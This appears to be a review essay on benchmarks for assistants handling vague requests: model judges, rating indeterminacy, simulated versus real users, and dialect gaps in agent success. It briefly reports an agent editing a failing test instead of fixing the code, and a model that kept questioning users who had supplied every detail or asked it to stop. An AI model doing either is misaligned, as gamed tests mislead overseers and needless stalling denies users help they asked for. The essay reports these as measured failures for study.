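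Sun and colleagues also trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model, with rewards for completing the task, asking questions that were easy to answer and following the user's preference. Its preference score rose from 69.1% to 89.3% on software tasks and from 64.8% to 76.9% on research tasks. When they rewarded only task success, the score fell to 57.4% and 48.2%, even though the model got better at both kinds of task.

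## Grading answers when several could be right

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) use the question "Is coffee good for you?" to argue that nobody can grade an answer to such a question properly without knowing something about the user. If an assistant answers by describing antioxidants and mental alertness, a grader who pictures a healthy adult might mark the answer as good, while one who pictures someone with high blood pressure might mark it as bad. Each is right about the person they have in mind, so adding a third grader wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

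To see how common the problem is, they had GPT-4o label 3,580 queries sampled from five collections that researchers use to test chatbots. A query could get several labels, and GPT-4o marked 76.17% as open-ended, 27.46% as closed (needing one short, specific answer), 18.69% as subjective, 18.27% as incomplete and 1.87% as ambiguous. The open-ended share is a poor measure of missing details because it includes queries such as "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?", which an assistant could handle reasonably well without asking anything. The incomplete queries, such as "What is the best team in the league?", are closer to the yoga request, and they make up less than a fifth of the total.

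A second count included only the queries that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all classified as needing more context. It was higher, at 1,881 queries, or 53%.

### Giving the graders a user

Malaviya and colleagues invented a user for each of those 1,881 queries. The three models wrote follow-up questions with possible answers, such as whether the coffee drinker has hypertension, and the researchers kept the questions that all three rated important, an average of 9.32 per query. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question so that the answers described a consistent person. In a check of 154 queries, 251 people rated about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

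The researchers compared three settings. In the standard one, neither the answering models nor the graders knew anything about the user. In the second, only the graders were given details about the user. In the third, the answering models also got those details and could tailor their answers. Graders saw answers from two models and either picked the better one or called a tie. Three people judged each pair of answers to 100 queries, across three pairs of models and all three settings, for a total of 2,700 ratings. Five model judges also graded each pair, and no model judged its own answers.

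The table shows agreement, which is the average percentage of graders who gave the most common verdict.

| Graders | Models compared | No context | Graders have context | Graders and models have context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.67 | 75.00 | 76.00 |
| People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 65.99 | 71.33 | 74.67 |
| People | Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.33 | 74.00 | 74.33 |
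| Model judges | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.03 | 78.34 | 74.51 |
| Model judges | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 64.00 | 74.57 | 74.93 |
| Model judges | Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 73.22 | 80.98 | 75.94 |

The paper's text reports an improvement of roughly 3 to 10 points for model judges and 3 to 5 for people, but its table shows gains of 2.7 to 8.7 points for people. All six gains for model judges are statistically significant, but only the largest gain for people is.

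These percentages also look better than they are. If three people choose at random between the first answer, the second answer and a tie, all three agree 1/9 of the time, two agree 6/9 of the time and none agree 2/9 of the time, so their score is

1/9 × 100% + 6/9 × 67% + 2/9 × 33% = 63%

The 66% for Claude and Llama without context is therefore barely above chance. The published figures for that pair are consistent with all three people agreeing on 18 of every 100 queries, compared with about 11 by chance. In the third setting, even with a detailed description of the user, the figures are consistent with all three agreeing on only 34 of every 100.

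Some of the gain in agreement may come from the procedure. Graders who had the context marked whether each answer met each listed requirement before they picked a winner. A shared checklist tends to make graders agree even if its items don't matter much, and the coffee question's list of nine requirements is longer than most people asking about coffee would have.

Context also changed the model judges' favourite in all three pairs, but didn't change the human judges' favourite in any of them. Without context, the model judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%. When only the judges got context, they preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46%, although the answers were the same. In one of the other two pairs, the model judges had been nearly tied without context.

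When the answering models also had the context, model judges preferred GPT-4o to Gemini by 68% to 32%. People preferred it by 53% to 33%, although they had earlier preferred Gemini by 49% to 40%. GPT-4o may be better at tailoring an answer, so this reversal doesn't show that the earlier graders were wrong. The human samples were also small, and the earlier preference for Gemini amounts to about 40 queries against 33. The evidence that missing context misleads graders therefore comes mainly from the model judges.

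Graders with context also gave better reasons for their verdicts, relying more often on the content of the answer and 5 to 7 percentage points less often on its style, length or tone.

### Whom the default answer suits

Giving context only to the graders can also show which users an untailored answer suits best. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate GPT-4o's untailored answers from 1 to 5 for relevance to different kinds of user. Ratings were higher for people from Western cultures, people with middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults.

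The paper presents this bias as a possibility, and the evidence for it is uneven. On 75 queries, people's ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, so the income result is weak. The test also covers only one model, from 2024, and newer models may have different defaults.

If the bias is real, ordinary grading could easily miss it, because a grader who knows nothing about the user may imagine the kind of person the answer suits and give it full marks.

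### One question with five correct answers

More recently, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) examined the same problem with current models in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*. They asked about Indian mutual funds, for which researchers can compute the right answer for every kind of user. Fund companies sell each fund in two plans, with the same investments but different fees. One question is "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" Over three years, one of the fund's plans returned 14.72% a year and the other 13.97%. Allowing for other periods and ways of investing, the paper lists five correct figures, from 13.66% to 15.67%.

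A benchmark that stores 14.72% as the only right answer marks four true answers wrong, but one that accepts any figure the fund's records support passes an answer about a plan the user doesn't own. Yadav and colleagues call it "frame collapse" when an assistant settles on one reading without checking it or telling the user.

GPT-6.1 Sol was tested as a judge to see whether it could catch wrong answers. It graded 162 answers, including 96 wrong ones and 61 acceptable ones. Other models had written each answer from a single, poorly labelled record. In one record, a field called "growth" held a month's change in assets, and a model reported it as the net inflow of money.

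| Judge knows which reading the user meant | Judge also sees | Wrong answers passed (of 96) | Acceptable answers rejected (of 61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Nothing more | 18 | 15 |
| Yes | The data | 43 | 15 |
| Yes | The data and what each field means | 0 | 23 |
| No | The data | 53 | 15 |
| No | The data and what each field means | 42 | 17 |

Showing the judge the data made it worse, presumably because the wrong figure appeared in the data and so looked well supported. With the field definitions and the user's intended reading, the judge passed no wrong answers. Without the intended reading, it passed 42, all based on a different, unstated reading of a vague question. Sol is a much newer model than Malaviya's judges, but it still needed the user's intended reading to reject these answers. Even with that reading, it was unreliable, rejecting 23 of the 61 acceptable answers.

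Yadav and colleagues propose storing a reference answer for every interpretation of a question and scoring whether the assistant established or stated the interpretation it used. AmbigQA did something similar in 2020 by listing every plausible answer to a factual question. Nobody has yet tested Yadav and colleagues' proposal on judges, and it depends on someone being able to list the interpretations. This is easier for questions about Indian mutual funds, whose variants are set by regulation, than for questions about coffee, which many kinds of people might ask and for which no comparable list exists.

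### When more than one rating is reasonable

Before researchers rely on a model judge, they usually compare its ratings with people's. Several people rate the same answers, the researchers merge those ratings into one "gold" label per answer, and they choose the judge that matches the labels most often. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that this method can select the wrong judge when an answer has more than one reasonable rating, which they call rating indeterminacy.

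Suppose people rate ten answers as helpful or unhelpful. Six have one clear rating. For the other four, both ratings are reasonable, but people who have to pick one choose "helpful". Judge A gets two of the six clear cases wrong and rates the other four "helpful". Judge B gets all six right and rates the other four "unhelpful". The usual method selects the judge that matches people most often, so it selects Judge A, with eight matches to Judge B's six, even though all of Judge B's ratings were reasonable.

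Collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't fix this. Let *y* be the share of people who consider only "helpful" reasonable, *b* the share who consider both ratings reasonable, and *f* the chance that someone in the second group picks "helpful" when forced to choose. Then

share who pick "helpful" = y + f · b

Suppose raters must choose either "helpful" or "unhelpful", and 60% pick "helpful". It could be that 60% accept only "helpful" and 40% accept only "unhelpful". Or 20% could accept only "helpful", 40% only "unhelpful", and 40% both, with this last group always picking "helpful" when forced to choose. The forced ratings are identical, but 40% of raters would accept "unhelpful" in the first case and 80% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no mistakes, forced ratings reveal the underlying opinions only if the options cover every combination of ratings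 that a person could consider reasonable.

The remedy is to let people tick every rating they consider reasonable and compare the judge with the share of people who accept each one. A version that takes less work adds a third option, such as "maybe", and tells people to use it whenever both ratings are reasonable. In simulations, judges selected using one rating per item with the extra option were as good as those selected using three ratings per item without it.

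The size of the effect is less certain. In the first version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues used five models to judge whether online comments were toxic. The dataset contained only forced ratings, so they had to assume what share of the people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 20% or less, the usual method selected the best judge. At 30%, it selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose decisions matched people's on 55% of comments, while Mistral Small's would have matched on 84%. That is 34% fewer matches, but the result depends on the assumed share, which nobody had measured.

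The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In its tests, judges selected with forced ratings performed as much as 31% worse than judges selected with the new method.

Malaviya's method removes the disagreement about coffee by describing one user, while Guerdan's records both verdicts as reasonable. Which method is fairer to an assistant depends on whether the assistant could have learned about the user. If it could have asked about blood pressure but didn't, a benchmark can reasonably grade its answer for a user with hypertension. If it had to answer immediately, it is more accurate to record that the verdict depends on the user.

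### What each way of grading gives up

Most benchmarks of vague requests avoid open-ended grading by fixing in advance what the user wants. With a hidden record of the user's wishes, a benchmark can count questions and check details, but it also treats a sensible question outside the record as an error. For example, an agent booking dinner for three might ask whether anyone has a food allergy. If the record lists only the time and the number of people, the question lowers the agent's precision in *iPrefBench*, and a similar one in HiL-Bench would get the reply "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues are slightly more lenient. They accept a question that only partly overlaps with a missing detail if a helpful person would naturally give that detail in reply.

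Grading against the record also fails results that would suit other people. In *iPrefBench*, a table for two at seven would please many users, but it fails because the user, Jordan, wants a table for three at 7:30. This is fair because the agent could have asked, but it would be arbitrary in a benchmark where nobody answers the agent's questions.

Rubrics allow more variety, since any study plan that meets the listed criteria passes, however it is organised. But they miss anything their writer forgot to list, and the judge can't correct a bad criterion. *iPrefBench* instructs its judge to follow the literal wording of each criterion, even if the user's request seems to demand more or less. This makes verdicts consistent, but an agent that fails a debatable criterion, like the one about bar seating, loses a mark every time. PrefDisco's rubrics grade from 1 to 5, which suits matters of degree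 but leaves the judge to decide what separates a 3 from a 4.

Programming benchmarks can grade answers with software tests, which accept any code that behaves correctly and don't depend on a judge's opinion. But tests only work for things a computer can run, and when the request is vague, somebody has to choose one correct behaviour before writing them. HiL-Bench requires exact resolutions, such as a particular separator with no spaces, so code with a different but equally sensible separator fails.

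Bad work can also pass tests. If the correct database query returns no rows, any wrong query that returns no rows looks correct, so Trinh and colleagues rejected tasks with an empty result. One type of failure they list is an agent changing a failing test instead of fixing the code.

Answers are easiest to grade when the assistant chooses from a fixed set of options. UserBench labels which of its 18 flights or hotels satisfy the traveler, so it needs no judge for the final choice. But the assistant can't suggest anything outside the list, such as travelling a day later, and it can pick a correct option by luck. The format also suits some requests less well. Turning the coffee question into a choice between four written answers would test whether an assistant recognises a good answer, which is easier than writing one.

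### Judges that have to work out what applies

In some tests, the judge has no record of what the user wants and has to infer it from past conversations, as the assistant does. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models do this as judges. It has 403 scenarios in which a user's earlier statements should still apply, carry over to a related task or no longer apply. In one, a user first insists on an entirely online format and later prefers a mix of online and in person. Each scenario has one correct reply and one with a deliberate error. The judge reads a single reply with the full history and decides whether it uses the history correctly, too little or too much.

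Two people and several models graded the same 100 scenarios. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of errors each judge caught, and the last shows the percentage of correct replies each judge rejected.

| Judge | Preference ignored | Irrelevant preference applied | Wrong preference or wrong weight | Correct replies rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of two) | 94.4 | 56.3 | 81.3 | 5.5 |
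| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 26.0 |
| GLM-5 | 58.3 | 60.0 | 54.2 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 54.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0 | 32.5 | 29.2 | 1.0 |

People were much better than the models at noticing when a reply had ignored a preference. Kimi K2.5 detected irrelevant preferences better than people did, but it also rejected a quarter of the correct replies, so part of its lead may come from rejecting replies more often. Over the whole benchmark, a program that always answered "too much" would catch 67.7% of the errors, slightly more than Kimi's 66.5%, while rejecting every correct reply. The public version of the paper omits the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the fifth model tested, so a stronger judge may do better than these four.

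When a reply ignored a user's preference, the models' most common mistake was to decide that it had used the history too much, which happened in 26.6% of these cases. Highlighting the relevant parts of the history helped only slightly, so finding the evidence wasn't the main difficulty. Judges picked the correct reply 89.0% of the time when they compared two replies side by side, but when they scored each reply separately, the correct one got the higher score in only 63.0% of pairs, mostly because the scores tied. A benchmark that tests whether a single answer is good enough therefore can't rely on the side-by-side figure.

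The people's 56.3% needs a different explanation, which may be that some of the replies Liu and colleagues labelled as errors were acceptable. When people decided how much each earlier statement should count without seeing the benchmark's decisions, they agreed with those decisions 86.3% of the time. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a preference for quiet restaurants should affect the choice of a hotel, and a forced choice between "correct" and "too much" hides that disagreement, as Guerdan and colleagues describe.

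### How small errors add up

Even with a complete record, a judge makes mistakes, and strict scoring multiplies them. Suppose that a judge is right on 95% of criteria, that its errors are independent, and that a task has five criteria. It gets all five right

0.95⁵ = 77%

of the time. The damage falls mostly on good work. If an agent has met all five criteria, a single mistake by the judge makes the task a failure, which happens 23% of the time. If the agent has missed one criterion, it wrongly passes only when the judge errs on that criterion and on none of the others, and the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 4%.

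With this judge, a perfect agent would score 77%. An agent that completes half of its tasks and misses a single criterion on each of the rest would score 0.5 × 77% + 0.5 × 4% = 41%. The measured gap between the two agents would be less than 40 points, although the real gap is 50.

The judge in *iPrefBench* seems to do better than this. The average task has 4.96 criteria, and on 100 runs the judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of criteria and 97.0% of task verdicts. If its errors were independent, it would grade all the criteria of a task correctly about 80% of the time. The seven agents completed about 35% of their tasks on average. Even if the judge never passed a failed task, its agreement on task verdicts would then be about

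0.35 × 80% + 0.65 × 100% = 93%

The actual figure is higher, perhaps because the judge's errors cluster in a few runs or fall on tasks that had failed anyway. With only 100 runs, chance could also explain the difference.

Only one person annotated each run, so the check doesn't show how often two people would have disagreed. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was also one of the seven agents, which could have biased it towards its own work. When the researchers regraded every run with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the two judges agreed on 96.4% of task verdicts, so any bias is probably small.

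An error rate of 3% still matters when agents' scores are close. It amounts to about four of the 130 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5 leads both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 by four tasks.

Other benchmarks have checked their judges in different ways, often on small samples.

| Source | What people checked | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *iPrefBench* | Verdicts on criteria and tasks | 100 runs | 95.7% and 97.0% agreement |
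| Trinh and colleagues | Whether a question targets a missing detail | Size not stated | 97% precision, 91% recall |
| Wang and colleagues | Automatic scoring of questions and tool calls | 50 cases | 90% accuracy |
| Qian and colleagues, on IN3 | GPT-4's matching of questions to details | About 5% | All passed |
| *PrefIx* | Scores for following interaction preferences | 20 conversations | Correlation of 0.75 |

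The results aren't directly comparable because matching a question to a list is easier than judging a whole conversation. For HiL-Bench, two people labelled each question independently and a third settled disagreements, which is a stronger check than using a single annotator.

Trinh and colleagues also used a model to sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause, and report that its labels matched almost perfectly when they repeated the process (0.928, where 1 is perfect). Consistent labels can still be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake every time. The researchers looked for such mistakes by reading random samples of the labels, but did not publish an accuracy figure.

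Nearly all of these checks test whether the judge applies the record as a person would, not whether the record is right. In *iPrefBench*, the judge and the annotators worked from the same criteria, so they can agree perfectly and still be wrong if a criterion misstates what a user like Jordan would want. To find such errors, a second person would have to write down what the same request leaves out without seeing the first list. When Rao and Daumé III asked pairs of experts to choose the best question for a post, the two experts seldom chose the same one.

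## Simulated users and real ones

In most of these benchmarks, a language model plays the user and answers the assistant's questions. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), which tests how models clarify software requirements, gives the usual reasons for simulating users. A simulated user takes less time and money than a person, and other researchers can repeat the experiment on a large scale. It also responds to every assistant in the same way, whereas a person who has played the same traveler for several assistants knows what the next one is likely to ask and may be tired of answering.

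The drawback of a simulated user is that the benchmark's designers have to decide how forthcoming it is, and this choice can affect the score as much as the assistant's questions do.

### What the user is allowed to say

Suppose a user asks for "a cabin for a weekend away". The hidden record has three details: the weekend of 13 June, as cheap as possible, and dogs allowed. The assistant asks which weekend the user means and how much they want to spend.

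| Reply rule | Reply | Details obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer everything | "The weekend of 13 June, as cheap as possible, and I'm bringing my dog." | 3 of 3 |
| Answer only what is asked | "The weekend of 13 June, as cheap as possible." | 2 of 3 |
| Give one detail at a time | "The weekend of 13 June." | 1 of 3 |
| Answer indirectly | "My exams end on 12 June and I'm leaving the next day. I'm still paying off my last holiday." | 0 to 2 of 3, depending on what the assistant works out |
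| Volunteer a preference after a stall | After three failed questions: "I'm bringing my dog." | 1 of 3 |
| Give a fixed refusal | "Irrelevant question." | 0 of 3 |
| Give no reply | – | 0 of 3 |

The stall and the refusal depend on the simulator rejecting the two-part question. NoisyToolBench, for example, might reject it because it may not be close enough in meaning to either stored question.

The same question can therefore earn a recall anywhere from 0% to 100%. Some scoring rules avoid this variation. IN3's recover rate would be 2/3 in every row, because it counts what the assistant asked about and ignores the reply. AM-Bench provides no replies, but its estimate of success with answers would assume that the question restored all three details.

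Benchmarks also differ in how their simulated users answer questions that the record doesn't cover. Pu and colleagues have their simulator tell the agent to use its best judgement, which is more helpful than HiL-Bench's reply of "irrelevant question". The simulated user in *MultiVerse* is "lazy, passive" by default. When it isn't clear whether to correct the agent, it is instructed to prefer silence or a short acknowledgement. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) defends a passive user as a worst case that is still common, since people often type a short request and expect the model to take the initiative.

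Simulated users don't always follow their instructions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) told its simulated user to reveal one detail at a time. A model judge checked 667 of the simulated user's answers to each of two trained assistants, and found two or more hidden details in 31% of the answers to one assistant and 20% of the answers to the other. The simulated user seldom volunteered details on unrelated topics, which made up 1% and 3% of the details it stated.

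A weak simulator can also give wrong answers. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) checked replies to eight ambiguous questions. A model with 7 billion parameters gave a reply consistent with the hidden intent every time, while one with 3 billion did so only once. With the smaller model as the user, an assistant could ask the right question and still get the wrong information.

### When people play the customer

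In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated user of τ-bench with people. In τ-bench, a customer asks an agent to complete a task such as changing a flight or returning an order. A program then gives a reward of 1 if the final database matches the expected one and 0 otherwise. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They also had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 in both cases.

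The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode". Success rates with four models trained to imitate people were lower than with real people, but the researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions.

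The conversations suggest that simulated customers are easier to serve because they write fuller messages and are less blunt when something goes wrong. In one retail task, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code. A person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same facts in full sentences and finished in three. Overall, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. When an agent opened the wrong airline reservation, a person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else.

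The *User-Sim Index* (USI) measures how closely a simulator resembles people. Four of its six parts compare behaviour: style (D1), the amount of information in messages (D2), clarification (D3) and reactions to errors (D4). For each habit, let M be the simulator's rate and H the human rate. Then

similarity = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, so the similarity is 100 × 30.6/64.3 = 48. Each part is the average over its habits. The full index is

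USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the service match people's. ECE, the calibration error, is the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, averaged over groups of tasks of similar difficulty. The top row of the table compares groups of people with one another.

| User | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | Eval | ECE | USI |
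|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4 | 73.5 | 56.0 | 43.6 | 68.8 | 0.086 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.101 | 61.7 |
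| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 0.192 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest USI of the 31 simulators. A more capable model isn't necessarily a better simulator, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points lower than the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The index is less useful for choosing a benchmark's simulator, because it gives style the same one-sixth weight as how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its rate with people. Gemini 2.5 Flash has one of the lower USIs, but its calibration error is close to the human figure and smaller than DeepSeek's. A researcher who only wants to know how often an agent would succeed with people might reasonably prefer Gemini.

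Other comparisons have found similar differences in style. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, collected 2,124 conversations in which 146 people planned trips, meals, gifts or how to learn a skill, and 1,856 in which language models played the user. The models wrote about 178 tokens per message, compared with 37 for people. The models gave positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25.1% for people, and promised to follow the assistant's advice in 95.6%, compared with 13.6%. The two groups had different tasks and assistants, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps. Long messages also make missing details easier to recover, because one answer can contain several of them.

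Simulators can also react to disagreement differently than real users do, which matters when a request rests on a mistake. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real conversations in which an assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said. Real users pushed back 20.5% of the time after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement, while one GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Another GPT-based simulator and two Claude simulators were close to real users, so researchers need to check the particular simulator they use.

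### The reward and the customer's opinion

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked the participants whether the agent had completed the task and how good the service was. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of qualities such as efficiency and smoothness hardly differed between the two sets of conversations.

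The program may have been right in some of those cases, since a customer can leave satisfied without knowing that the agent recorded the wrong item. The survey also let participants say that the agent had correctly refused a request because of company policy, and 81% of the conversations where they said this had a reward of 1. Such a refusal can be the right outcome for the company without feeling like a success to the customer. But τ-bench has known faults in its tasks and rewards, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the program. A benchmark that reports only the reward doesn't measure whether people liked the service.

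A model's ratings aren't a good substitute for people's. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, and it rated task success slightly lower.

### Speakers of different kinds of English

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested GPT-4o on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that simulated the customer. GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Two equally good agents could therefore appear almost nine points apart if they were tested with different simulators.

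They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four tasks. The US participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The calibration error here is the average gap, in percentage points, between the success rate with GPT-4o as the customer and the rate with people.

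| Participants | Agent's success (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The agent did worse with AAVE speakers, and the simulator predicted their results less accurately. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in success between the two US groups was 19 points, although there were only 22 AAVE speakers of that age. The overall gap remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But dialect and race coincided in their sample, so the study can't fully separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The differences between countries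 were not statistically significant.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulator. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40.0% of those with a simulator. The first figure may make real customers look more difficult than they are, because a participant playing a role is more likely to forget to ask for a refund to a gift card than a customer who wants one.

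### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zhou and colleagues found that simulators overestimate success, while Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulator but succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

Much of the difference comes from how the studies chose and grouped tasks. Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with the simulator and selected three tasks at each of six levels, from no successes to five. They then compared people's results with those same runs. At the lowest level, the simulated success rate is zero, so any success with a person counts as an underestimate, while at the top level the only possible error is an overestimate. Tasks can also land at the lowest level by chance. If the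 agent solves a task 20% of the time with the simulator, it has a 0.8⁵ = 33% chance of failing five times in a row, and the task would probably look easier if the researchers ran it again.

Averaged over all six levels, the simulated success rate is 50% by design, compared with 45.2% for US participants. The simulator therefore makes the task easier on average in this study too, though the gap is smaller than the largest one in Zhou and colleagues' study. For speakers of Standard American English, the simulated and human averages are almost equal.

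The agents, the simulators and the mix of tasks also differed. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role well enough, which may have removed some of the more difficult customers. Seshadri and colleagues don't report a similar filter.

### Vague, contradictory and mistaken users

Some benchmarks make their simulated users difficult on purpose. *ClarifyMT-Bench* has 1,020 ambiguous requests, each paired with a clarifying question. Language models wrote six kinds of reply to each question, making 6,120 short dialogues. The tested model reads a dialogue and decides whether to answer or ask again. The example in the table is a request for a three-day trip, followed by a question about the destination, dates, budget and activities. The figures are percentages of correct decisions across the whole benchmark, and the last column shows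 the score a program would get by always asking again.

| User | Reply | Correct decision | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Always asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Kyoto, 12–14 March, about $800, temples | Answer | 69.2 | 36.8 | 96.6 | 0 |
| Vague | Somewhere in Japan in early spring | Ask | 81.9 | 94.8 | 36.5 | 100 |
| Off topic | Is Japan safe right now? | Ask | 89.1 | 96.1 | 60.3 | 100 |
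| Contradictory | Keep it cheap, then make it fancy | Ask | 82.0 | 91.9 | 42.4 | 100 |
| Mistaken | Kyoto, near the Eiffel Tower | Ask | 69.9 | 93.7 | 38.8 | 100 |
| Refusing | Anything is fine, just make the plan | Answer | 40.7 | 35.6 | 72.9 | 0 |
| Average | | | 72.1 | 74.8 | 57.9 | 66.7 |

*ClarifyMT-Bench* reports that models tend to answer too early. Qwen2.5-7B did, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly made the opposite mistake and kept questioning users who had given every detail or asked it to stop. Two of the ten models tested scored below the program that always asks a question.

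The paper also reports that accuracy drops sharply as a conversation goes on, but its second-turn figure seems to be the share of dialogues in which the model got both decisions right. That share would be lower than the first-turn figure even if the model were just as accurate on each turn. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 77.7% on the first turn, before the user's reply, and 56.9% on the second. Multiplying its first-turn figure by its average in the table above gives almost the same result (77.7% × 72.1% = 56.0%), and for all ten models this calculation comes within about one point of the second-turn figure.

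*DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to act on the user's replies. It uses 200 tasks with databases and operating systems and 150 with online services, all of which at least two of three reference models had solved. Each task is then given one of four faults: an unclear goal, a false assumption, a missing or wrong value, or ambiguous wording. The simulated user knows the original goal and has one of five personalities: rational, intuitive, dependent, avoidant or spontaneous.

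When agents couldn't ask questions, the faults reduced their success on the database and operating-system tasks by an average of 41% to 50%, depending on the fault. Letting agents ask questions helped on these tasks. When a value was missing or wrong, for example, asking raised Qwen3's success rate from 45% to 68%.

On the online services, average success with ambiguous wording fell by 25 points when agents could ask questions, which Bao and colleagues call a "Clarification Paradox". Three of the seven models account for 93% of the fall. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 64% to 5%, Llama 4 from 68% to 6%, and Qwen3 from 75% to 32%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 changed by less than two points. Bao and colleagues found that agents that could ask sometimes formatted their tool calls wrongly or gave up too soon. The drop is therefore better evidence that some models mishandled the option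 to ask than that clarification itself is harmful.

Agents succeeded least often with avoidant users, who are reluctant to give details (56.6% on average). They did slightly better with intuitive users, who speak vaguely and rely on feelings (69.8%), than with rational ones (67.3%), perhaps because the simulator's vague replies still contained the necessary facts. Two people correctly identified the personalities from the replies 87% and 81% of the time, so the five types are distinguishable. This doesn't show how common the types are among real users or whether real users behave like them.

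### Users who don't know what they want

Using a hidden record assumes the user already has an answer to every question on it. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying their first hiking boots. Tread depth affects which ground is safe to walk on, but a beginner who has never heard of it can't state a preference. A simulated user with a preferred depth on record would answer immediately, so the benchmark would reward an assistant for asking a question the beginner couldn't answer.

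In one study, researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, such as the price, neckline and material. For each feature, participants could state a preference, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Some of these preferences may have been weak, since the researchers counted any written answer as a preference.

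The CoShop benchmark simulates a shopper who can state some preferences when asked, others only after seeing products, and others only after an explanation. After up to five turns, the agent recommends five products and the shopper picks one, using only the preferences formed so far. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94.3% of the time when it had every preference from the start. When it had to talk to the shopper instead, the shopper chose the right product 27.6% of the time. The second figure is lower partly because the shopper can overlook the right product even when the agent recommends it.

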